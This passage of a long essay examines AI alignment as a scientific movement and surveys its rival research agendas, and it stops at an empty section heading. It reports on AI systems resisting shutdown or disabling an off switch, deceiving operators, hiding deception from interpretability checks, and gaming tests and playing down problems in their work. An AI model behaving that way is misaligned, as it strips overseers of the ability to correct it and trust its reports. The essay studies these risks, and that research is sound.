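# How shared concern about AI risk held together groups with incompatible technical agendas

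## What is a scientific/intellectual movement, and is AI alignment one?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Most of the people who built the field, from the early 2000s onwards, feared that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They disagreed about how such an AI would go wrong, and many expected each other's research to fail. Yet for about two decades they applied to the same funders, argued on the same forums and used the same name for their work.

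The term "AI alignment" has never had settled boundaries. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes alignment as the first focus of AI safety and traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer from outside academia, both of whom presented human-level AI as an existential risk. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many definitions of the wider field also confine it, explicitly or implicitly, wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm. People in the field use the two terms less consistently. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes its author's 2021 doctoral thesis, which called alignment the term more specific to existential risk, and a remark the author later heard from a researcher: "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

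Several technical groups worked on AI alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, pursued agent foundations, the mathematics of idealized reasoning and goal-directed agents. Prosaic alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, assumed that advanced AI would come from methods like today's machine learning and worked on those methods. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for value learning, in which an AI system is uncertain about what people want and infers it from their behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations.

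Many of the recruits and much of the money came through effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community, neither of which was a research group. EA is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that EA's members treat reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of alignment took place.

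### The theory

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), the sociologists Frickel and Gross proposed that new subfields and schools of thought arise much as social movements do. They defined scientific/intellectual movements (SIMs) as "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals, so research that meets no resistance is not a SIM.

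The theory is neutral on whether a movement's ideas are true. Frickel and Gross follow a tradition in the sociology of science that uses social processes to explain why people accept ideas, whether true or false, so calling alignment a movement leaves open whether advanced AI is dangerous. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller, 2025) mentions two of Frickel and Gross's cases: T. H. Morgan's fruit-fly genetics, which succeeded, and the "psychologism" of early twentieth-century German philosophy, which tried to ground logic in psychology and failed as a movement.

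From such cases Frickel and Gross drew four propositions, each holding other things equal:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when eminent people in a field object to the direction the field has taken.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions in the field and around it give it access to key resources.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more "micromobilization contexts" it can reach, meaning local settings where members have sustained contact with possible recruits.
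4. Its success depends on how well its members present their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

Status matters in the first proposition because dissent is risky. A senior scholar with a secure post can risk a break with colleagues that a junior one usually cannot. Frickel and Gross also think the grievance has to be real, since hope of advancement alone would not justify the risk. *R5* (2023), a detailed set of reading notes on the article, records one of their examples, Harold Garfinkel's opposition to Talcott Parsons, the dominant American sociological theorist of the mid-twentieth century. That opposition led to ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of social life. Newcomers can also supply the grievance. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* cites the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the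 1960s and found that the received wisdom did not match their experience.

The second proposition rests on what Frickel and Gross call the intellectual opportunity structure, which is the set of resources objectively available to a movement, together with the movement's degree of independence in relation to them. The basic resources are money and chances to publish. Jobs also matter, because people who cannot earn a living from a research programme tend to leave it. So does prestige, which is scarce because a field can take only a few positions seriously at a time. Movements also need organizational resources such as departments, personal networks and channels of communication. A movement can improve its opportunity structure somewhat, but most of it depends on circumstances its members do not control, such as whether universities are hiring.

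According to Frickel and Gross, movements recruit in laboratories, at conferences and research retreats, and in academic departments, especially those with graduate students. To present the movement to recruits, its members have to offer an identity that fits how recruits already see themselves as intellectuals, tell a history of the movement, and distinguish it from its competitors. Veigl and colleagues found this history-telling among supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, a recent challenge to gene-centred evolutionary biology. The biologists they interviewed claimed as a forefather Conrad Waddington, a developmental biologist whom they thought his contemporaries had overlooked.

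### Where alignment fits the definition and where it strains it

Frickel and Gross list six features of a scientific/intellectual movement, and alignment most plainly has the one they call organized collective action. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the community's online forums, career programmes and policy advocacy, along with organizations and academic groups that attracted sizable donations. Alignment fits the theory less well in its relationship to universities. In the theory, members of a successful movement eventually need secure academic posts, and departments pass on its culture, but alignment researchers built much of their own infrastructure outside academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a parallel system in which young researchers get training, find funding and publish their own work, partly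 because people who expect human-level AI within a couple of years see little point in waiting for a journal.

A SIM's core practices must also be contentious. For a long time AI researchers mostly ignored alignment; *Diary of a Doomer* describes surprise at how few of them took an interest, even out of curiosity. Indifference is not quite the resistance the definition requires, although the two may feel much the same to someone looking for a job or a publication. According to the same account, the wider field later took up alignment because its methods made large language models more useful, and worry about extinction had little to do with it. Some of the practices therefore stopped being contentious, while the concern behind them remained so.

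Frickel and Gross regard every SIM as political because its members want attention, positions and money that others now hold. Alignment fits that description, and is arguably more political than they expected a SIM to be. They expected SIMs to have smaller aims than social movements, so small that the public might never notice them, and to put little at risk beyond the participants' reputations. Many people in alignment wanted to change what companies build and what governments allow. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, refers to a relatively small group's outsized influence on policy. Veigl and colleagues, working on evolutionary biology, had already argued that SIMs are less distinct from political activism than Frickel and Gross assumed, and alignment looks like another example.

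The feature concerning aims is too broad to be much of a test. A SIM may raise a neglected topic, introduce a new theory or method, or redraw the boundaries of a field. Alignment researchers have attempted all of these, but so has almost any new research group.

SIMs are also temporary. They end when they disappear or settle into a stable form such as a subfield. Alignment has lasted long enough that the second ending looks likelier. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes and agencies entered a field that previously had one main donor. This shift may be a sign that alignment is stabilizing, though nobody can confirm that while the movement is still under way.

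The remaining criterion is that a SIM should have a "more or less coherent program for scientific or intellectual change", with a core of knowledge that its main participants consciously work towards. Frickel and Gross allow participants to disagree about the ideas, as long as they remain oriented to a core. It is difficult to say what that core was in AI alignment.

One candidate for a common programme is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later headed the AI company Anthropic. *Mind the Gap!* credits it with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their reward signal, supervision that scales to tasks people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. This programme belonged to only one wing of the community. *What just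 happened?* presents the paper as an early step in a shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach, which it then traces mainly through Christiano's public arguments. Because the community still had to be persuaded out of its earlier approach, it did not have a common programme at the time.

Later evidence does not show much more unity. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found no consensus about what mistakes the movement had made, and some participants worried less about a single disastrous system than about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human control. Participants were most enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and black-box evaluations (which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it), but this partial overlap falls well short of a shared programme.

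The evolutionary biologists are a useful comparison because they were also a mixed coalition to whom one large funder mattered. Veigl and colleagues describe ecologists, epigeneticists, developmental biologists and philosophers, some of whom shared a $7.5 million grant from the Templeton Foundation. But their ideas could be combined. An organism can alter its surroundings in ways that affect its descendants' evolution, and it can also pass on traits by routes other than DNA. Evidence for either helps the common case against a purely genetic account. The alignment agendas were harder to combine because each rested on its own expectation of what advanced AI would be like. If one expectation was right, some of the work that depended on another was probably wasted.

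Frickel and Gross's definition is broad enough to apply in two ways. Either the whole coalition was one movement that shared very little, roughly the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that research done in advance could make it less likely, or each agenda was a small movement of its own and the coalition was an alliance among them. The single movement seems the better working assumption, mainly because it is easier to refute. It would be wrong if the groups had separate recruits, separate funding and no common purpose beyond a label.

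### Agreeing on a problem without agreeing on its cause

Research on social movements has terms for describing a thin core of this kind. A movement's diagnostic frame is its account of what the problem is and what causes it, and its prognostic frame is its account of what should be done. Benford and Snow's (2000) review of the research, *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, stresses that people who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about why.

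Their example is the campaign for nuclear disarmament in the 1980s. Everyone in it feared nuclear war, but the groups fought, sometimes bitterly, over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, or one or both of the superpowers. Movements also divide over remedies, which Benford and Snow name as one of the main ways organizations within a movement differ. The American campaign against the death penalty developed one wing that sought abolition and another, of litigators, that tried to save clients one at a time. The two wings kept dealing with each other because each recognized that it needed the other.

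Alignment resembles the disarmament campaign more than it resembles an ordinary scientific school. Its members agreed that advanced AI might do irreversible harm, but disagreed about how the harm would come about and what to do about it. Benford and Snow add, with some caution, that a group's diagnosis of a problem tends to narrow the solutions it finds reasonable. If that holds here, an argument between two alignment groups about which research is worthwhile may really be an argument about how AI would cause harm, and evidence that one group's methods work will not necessarily persuade the other. Sociologists call such conflicts frame disputes.

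### A movement that had read the theory

In July 2014, MIRI published *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. Muehlhauser set out the six features and the four propositions, then asked who, apart from other sociologists, might use research like this to solve practical problems.

Frickel said the theory of scientific/intellectual movements could serve as "something like a recipe for building and sustaining expert collective action", though he thought it was still under development. The obvious users would be academics who want to change the direction of their field. In his view, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances strong enough to topple an orthodoxy or defeat a challenger. He called it largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science.

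After moving to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which examined how other young fields had grown. He chose cases partly because they looked similar to the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. He mainly found that the obvious ways to grow a field, such as funding workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, have mostly been tried and often work. He also found a warning in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates had courted the public before doing much technical work and had disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. The hostility that followed plausibly stunted both fields.

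The interview and the case studies show that at least one well-placed member of the coalition knew the theory and looked for practical lessons about how fields grow. They do not show that MIRI or Open Philanthropy made any particular decision because of it, and a grant-maker could easily think of funding a conference without it. Still, its possible influence makes the theory harder to test. If people in alignment sought out eminent allies because Frickel and Gross had said that such allies help, then finding those allies in the historical record is weak support for the theory. The outcomes are better evidence, since following the theory's advice does not guarantee success.

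### What the theory predicts

Frickel and Gross set out to explain how movements arise, gain adherents and win prestige. This is a somewhat different question from why people who disagree stay in the same movement, so deriving predictions about alignment from their theory requires some extrapolation.

If the first proposition is right, warnings from people outside computer science should have gained little support until eminent AI researchers took up the complaint, and growth should have sped up once they did. Substantial growth in members and money before then would count against the proposition.

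If resources matter as much as the second proposition implies, research directions should have expanded where funding was available. But *A genealogy of AI safety* found that interpretability received about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Grants leave out the salaries that AI companies pay their own researchers, however, so this result may reflect a poor measure of resources more than a failure of the theory.

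The third proposition, about recruitment, bears on whether there was one movement or several. If there was one, supporters of rival agendas should have met possible recruits in the same places. If newcomers to agent foundations and newcomers to interpretability came through different courses, conferences and forums, that would be evidence against a single movement.

On framing, we would expect the coalition's joint statements to emphasize the danger and stay vague about the remedy, and its worst disputes to arise when events force a choice among remedies. It would be surprising if a joint statement committed all the groups to one detailed research plan, or if members were as divided over whether catastrophe was possible as over how to prevent it.

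Whether shared funding or shared concern did more to hold the groups together is the hardest question to settle, because for most of the period they had both. The two effects can be distinguished when a group finds its own source of income, for instance from an AI company. If the coalition depended on shared funders, it should then weaken, and the newly independent group should lose interest in its old rivals. If it depended on shared concern, the group should keep arguing with them, hiring from among them and answering their objections even after it no longer needs anything from them.

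## What did the alignment groups disagree about?

Four agendas account for most of the technical disagreement in AI alignment: agent foundations, learning from human feedback, value learning and mechanistic interpretability. Their supporters all thought that a capable AI might pursue goals its designers never intended. They disagreed about how this would happen and whether experiments on existing machine learning systems could show how to prevent it.

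### Agent foundations

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described the failure that MIRI expected. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an AI much more intelligent than people would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. It would also have an incentive to deceive its operators and to resist their attempts to change it. It would have these incentives even without a human-like desire for power.

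Soares and Fallenstein doubted that testing would reveal the problem in time. In one of their examples, two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. An AI more intelligent than its designers might find far stranger solutions after leaving the laboratory, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal explanation of why a system would behave well, in addition to any tests it had passed.

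Such an explanation needs a precise statement of the problem and an account of why the practical system solves it. Theorists can work on the statement before the system exists, but the account has to wait. Soares and Fallenstein compared this work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea it would be hard to say why any practical chess program should be trusted. MIRI wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence.

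Standard theories of rational choice were a poor starting point because they place the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller and never has to think about himself. A real AI would be part of its environment, smaller than that environment, and made of parts it could alter. Demski and Garrabrant ask how such an AI could make decisions, model a world larger than itself, build a more intelligent successor with the same goals, and avoid creating subsystems with goals of their own.

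One example of their work is a puzzle called the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. The agent takes the $5 if the program proves that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10.

If the agent proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. "I take the $10" would then be false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing. Proving the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. So, given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

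Progress in this agenda meant clearer definitions and theorems about idealized agents, and it had very little effect on working software. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment more than with AI in general. They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave to an AI. They allowed that early smarter-than-human systems might do some of the later research, but only if people could trust the results.

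### Human feedback and scalable oversight

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* described two ways that building advanced AI with today's methods could fail. He thought both were more likely than the familiar story in which one malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

The gradual failure happens because machine learning is best at goals people can measure quickly. It is easy to measure whether an advertisement persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but hard to measure whether it helps him decide if he should. As AI improves, companies might raise profits by manipulating customers, and police might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would try to correct these measures until the system became too complicated for them to understand. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that they had lost control.

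The other failure is more abrupt. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that seeks influence will score well if that gains it influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that this would happen by default. These systems could be useful and apparently harmless for years, then fail together during a war or a cyberattack, when people could no longer recover.

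His remedy began with a way to teach goals that nobody can write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents in three repeating steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, for instance a video game.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network learns to predict these choices by assigning rewards to behaviour, and the agent trains to earn as much predicted reward as possible.

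If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). A clip with a predicted reward 1 higher than the other's should be preferred about 73% of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher about 88%. Training adjusts the network's predicted rewards until these probabilities fit people's choices. The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. People could give the feedback without knowing how to program a backflip, because they only had to recognize one.

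Training an AI on human judgments of short clips has a limit, since nobody can reliably recognize a good economic policy from a short clip. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI answer those, and the person combines their answers. The AI then trains to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. At first its answers are random and the person does all the work, but later the person mostly coordinates the copies. If all goes well, the result approximates what an enormous team of people could work out together.

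In experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the AI learned almost as quickly as one that received the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions from its supervisor, while ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. But the supervisor was a hand-written algorithm. As the three researchers pointed out, the experiments therefore didn't test whether people can split up real problems, which the whole proposal depends on.

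*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person also inspects the AI itself at intervals during training, with the AI's help. This added safeguard is meant to catch a system that gives good answers while pursuing something else. In this agenda, progress meant training methods that worked in experiments and that people could extend to harder tasks.

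### Value learning

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was most worried about machines with fixed objectives. People cannot write down everything they care about, so any objective they give a machine will probably be wrong somewhere. A machine that takes the objective as given has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting it. Russell's phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" explains why even a robot with no interest in survival will avoid being switched off: it cannot complete its task once it is off.

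The group modelled its alternative, value learning, as an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues described their method as a special case in which the person's only move is to state a preference.

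*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct, but the robot knows only the probabilities.

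| Robot's choice | Action is worth +10 (probability 0.6) | Action is worth −20 (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot should defer, because the person will stop the action only when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to defer by how much better deferring is than its next best choice, which is 6 in this case. They prove that this incentive is never negative when the person is perfectly rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

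Real people make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the person in the example chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is still better than switching off as long as the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so acting is better if the person is wrong even 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought a robot should sometimes overrule people in this way, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch.

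Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain robot is not much use. In the group's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but perform worse, and the loss in performance was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Progress here meant showing mathematically that a certain kind of machine would accept correction, and then finding algorithms to build it, which took longer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls AssistanceZero, also from 2025, the first scalable approach to solving assistance games, and reports that it helped effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

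### Fully updated deference

MIRI thought the off-switch result would fail in the cases where people most needed it. In the game, the robot defers because the person knows something it does not. Once it has learned everything it can from the person, it no longer has that reason to defer. MIRI called this the problem of fully updated deference.

In the example above, suppose the robot could disable its switch, study the person until it knew the value of the action, and only then decide. It would act in the good case and stop in the bad one, averaging 6, the same as if it deferred. If the person sometimes made mistakes, deferring would average less than 6, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named this as an important limitation of their model, in which the robot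 can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch.

Disabling the off switch would do little harm if the robot then learned the right values. MIRI was concerned about a robot whose designers had given it a faulty rule for inferring values from behaviour. After studying a person, the robot might be sure that an action was worth +10 when it was really worth −20. If the person reached for the switch, the robot would attribute this to human error.

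Russell and Yudkowsky argued about the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that included replies from both. Russell thought MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. He argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one at the start, for example by telling it that people must want paperclips and leaving only the colour uncertain. A robot that began with a broad range of possibilities would stay cautious, ask permission and keep observing. He also thought small errors were tolerable, because a robot whose idea of human preferences was off by 0.1% would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve on their own.

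Yudkowsky answered that the robot would stop learning once further evidence was no longer worth the effort of gathering it, even if it was still uncertain, and would then act on its best estimate. He expected that estimate to be far from human values under any rule that anyone knew how to write down. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that would not let people switch it off, though nobody would need to. If the programmers had left out a line of code, they would not be able to add it later.

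The post did not pick a winner, and it treated the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. MIRI seems to have been right about the off switch itself, and the Berkeley group's own theorem supports it: a robot that is certain what people want will defer to them only if they are perfectly rational. Russell had the better argument about whether a well-designed robot need ever get into that position. But his 99.9% figure assumes that people would lose only a little of what they value if their preferences were described slightly wrong. That assumption is open to dispute, since Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had warned that aggressively optimizing something merely correlated with what people want can lead to pathological behaviour.

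Later work has qualified the original result without settling the argument. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and the AI can have an incentive to disable the switch even when the person is fully rational. *The Oversight Game* mentions a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that ranks an AI's objectives in strict order of priority so that it accepts correction even without uncertainty about preferences. This may get around MIRI's objection, because the AI's deference would no longer depend on what it had left to learn.

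### Mechanistic interpretability

Chris Olah's starting point was that nobody knows what a neural network has learned. A network can pass every test by relying on some dangerous substitute for what its designers wanted, and they would see only the good results. The fullest early account of how his work might help is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which another researcher, Evan Hubinger, wrote after long exchanges with Olah and presented as his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.)

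By that account, Olah mainly hoped to audit a network before anyone used it. If researchers could read its internal computations and found a dangerous substitute goal, they could discard the network and train another. He also hoped that understanding would change how people build AI, much as engineers who had seen one bridge's structure analysed would notice when nobody had analysed the next. Researchers could also give a network feedback on how it reached an answer, though Olah and his co-authors warned that it might then learn to look right to the people inspecting it.

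Olah also had a more distant hope, which he called microscope AI. Researchers would train a network to predict data, look inside it to find out what it had learned about the world, and use that knowledge themselves, so nobody would have to build an AI that acts. Olah agreed that systems that act would probably outcompete this approach, and he did not rely on it.

His group measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. This standard is much more concrete than MIRI's. But it tests whether people can find a fault planted by a colleague, and an AI that was actively hiding something might be harder to catch.

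Olah was unusual in thinking that people could completely understand a large network if they were willing to examine every part of it. He had found that stronger image-recognition networks often had clearer internal concepts than weaker ones, and he expected this trend to continue up to roughly human ability. He thought networks beyond that point might use concepts that were clear but alien. His agenda is therefore more useful the longer AI stays near human level.

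### How sudden would the change be?

Several of these disagreements stem from different views about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Christiano expected it to be gradual and Yudkowsky expected it to be sudden, but people used these words differently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, records Nick Bostrom's definitions: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

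Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Much of what he called slow would be moderate at most by Bostrom's standard, and would still be faster than anything in economic history.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning the definition of a slow takeoff requires. Suppose AI can do everything people do, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that rise began, AI output was about 0.01, so the total had already grown from roughly 1.01 to 2. With some growth in human output, that would be a full doubling over four years, which would make the takeoff slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins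 when the total is only 1.5, and the takeoff is fast. The two views can therefore differ only over whether AI output triples or quadruples each year.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano saw the dispute as mostly about the period before anyone builds very powerful AI. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then. Many companies would be competing to make AI slightly more useful, leaving few large improvements for one group to discover suddenly. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that a small change in design might produce a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for technological ability, whereas AI companies work on useful ability directly.

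Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the speed of takeoff at length in conversations that MIRI organized in late 2021, but they agreed on little about what counted as evidence. Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play, contradicted Christiano's view of how progress happens. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky overestimated how large a jump the Go program AlphaGo had been. They found one question on which their forecasts differed, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought the result unlikely, so it is weak evidence about the speed of takeoff.

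### Do lessons from weak systems carry over?

The speed of takeoff matters for alignment research mainly because it affects how much people can learn in time. In one of the 2021 conversations listed in MIRI's index, Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah discussed why alignment might carry over to new situations less readily than ability does. A system that is good at planning tends to stay good at it when circumstances change, because its bad plans fail and the failures give it feedback. It gets no comparable feedback when it drifts away from what people wanted.

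Yudkowsky developed the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published in June 2022. He argued that people get only one attempt to align the first AI capable of killing everyone. They can experiment only on systems too weak to do that, and have to hope that their methods still work on a stronger one. He expected many methods to fail in that transition, because a stronger AI would have options the weaker one lacked and might realize that it had been behaving well only to pass its training.

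Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky later that month. He agreed that powerful AI might well deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, and that people would have only one chance with the first system able to do so. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating that claim with a different one, that people can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. Christiano thought researchers could study deception and reward-seeking in weaker systems and practise preventing them.

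They also disagreed about whether AI could help with alignment. Yudkowsky argued that people could not safely rely on plans or research from a very capable AI because they could not check its work well enough. Christiano answered that checking an idea is much easier than producing one in almost every field, and he expected AI to contribute a lot to alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. Iterated amplification depends on the same hope, since people use AI to help them supervise AI. Soares and Fallenstein had accepted part of this in 2014 but wanted people to solve the problem of trust first.

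Checking work is easier than producing it when there is an agreed test, as with a mathematical proof. This is less obviously true of a claim that some training method will still be safe in a far more capable system, where the decisive test may be one that nobody can repeat. How far Christiano's argument goes therefore depends on how much of alignment research is like checking a proof rather than predicting how future systems will behave.

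Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky has changed his position much. In a talk titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely danger arises in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares again stress the gap between systems people can safely experiment on and the first system where a mistake would be fatal.

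### Which disagreements were real incompatibilities?

The agendas overlapped more than their supporters sometimes implied. On the shared parts, people disagreed mostly about where to begin. Demski and Garrabrant list value learning and getting an AI to accept correction among their own open problems. Their worry about subsystems with separate goals closely resembles Christiano's worry about training that produces influence-seeking AI. Christiano's feedback method fits inside Russell's framework. Hubinger also suggested combining interpretability with amplification, so that a person helped by AI could inspect networks too alien for an unaided person to follow.

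Agent foundations and prosaic alignment were harder to reconcile. Some people at MIRI thought that nobody could align an AI built by today's methods without first understanding intelligence much better. If they were right, training on human feedback would teach a dangerous AI to appear safe, and better feedback would make the appearance more convincing. If Christiano was right that existing methods could be made safe and that powerful AI might come soon, a correct theory of ideal agents could still arrive too late to matter. He also thought MIRI's pessimism was premature, because it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If AI built by existing methods really couldn't be aligned, that would be worth knowing, since people would then have to prevent catastrophe by agreeing not to build it.

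Christiano and the Berkeley group had a less famous disagreement about value learning. A value-learning system needs an accurate model of human error to infer what people would want on questions too hard for them to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei argued that data could never settle which model of error is right, because nobody observes people's true preferences directly. If they are right, value learning fails on the tasks for which Christiano designed amplification, though it might work well for a household robot.

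Interpretability conflicted least with the other agendas, since almost any plan would benefit from seeing inside the AI. Yudkowsky objected that seeing a problem does not fix it. Researchers who found signs of deception in a network could train the signs away and leave the deception. Olah and his co-authors had pointed out a similar danger themselves. Yudkowsky therefore expected little from the work, while Olah saw the danger as a reason to be careful about using the tools in training. Auditing would still be valuable if developers were willing to discard a network that failed.

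### What language models have changed

Language models have largely settled what kind of AI people should prepare for. In 2016 Christiano argued for prosaic alignment because he saw a better than 10% chance that machine learning could produce general AI without fundamentally new ideas. Few people in the field would now put the chance that low. This strengthens the case for studying real networks, but it doesn't resolve MIRI's doubt about whether anyone can align them.

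Language models have also narrowed the dispute over how to tell an AI what people mean. In his exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky said that nobody knew how to give an AI an ordinary concept such as a paperclip as its goal and have it pursue real paperclips. Language models now usually interpret loosely worded instructions sensibly. The harder question is whether an AI that understands an instruction will keep following it when doing something else would score better.

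*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well. They write the expected answers to a test directly into a program, train on the data that evaluators will use to score them, and play down problems in their work. This is strong evidence for a concern the agendas shared, that optimizing a measure will produce behaviour nobody wanted. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's more specific picture of an AI with stable goals of its own, because the analysis describes the misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent.

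The evidence on takeoff is mixed. Language models came into wide use years before any AI could have overpowered humanity, which is the order Christiano expected. But world output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, and if AI becomes powerful enough soon, a one-year doubling could still come first. Christiano's definition would make that a fast takeoff, even though people had spent years using weaker systems.

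Now that language models can do useful research, the disagreement about AI doing alignment research is mainly about whether people can trust its work. A model that plays down problems in its own work is a poor assistant when people cannot easily check its answers, and Christiano's proposal depends on people noticing when a model does this.

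## How widely was the concern shared, and how deep was the disagreement?

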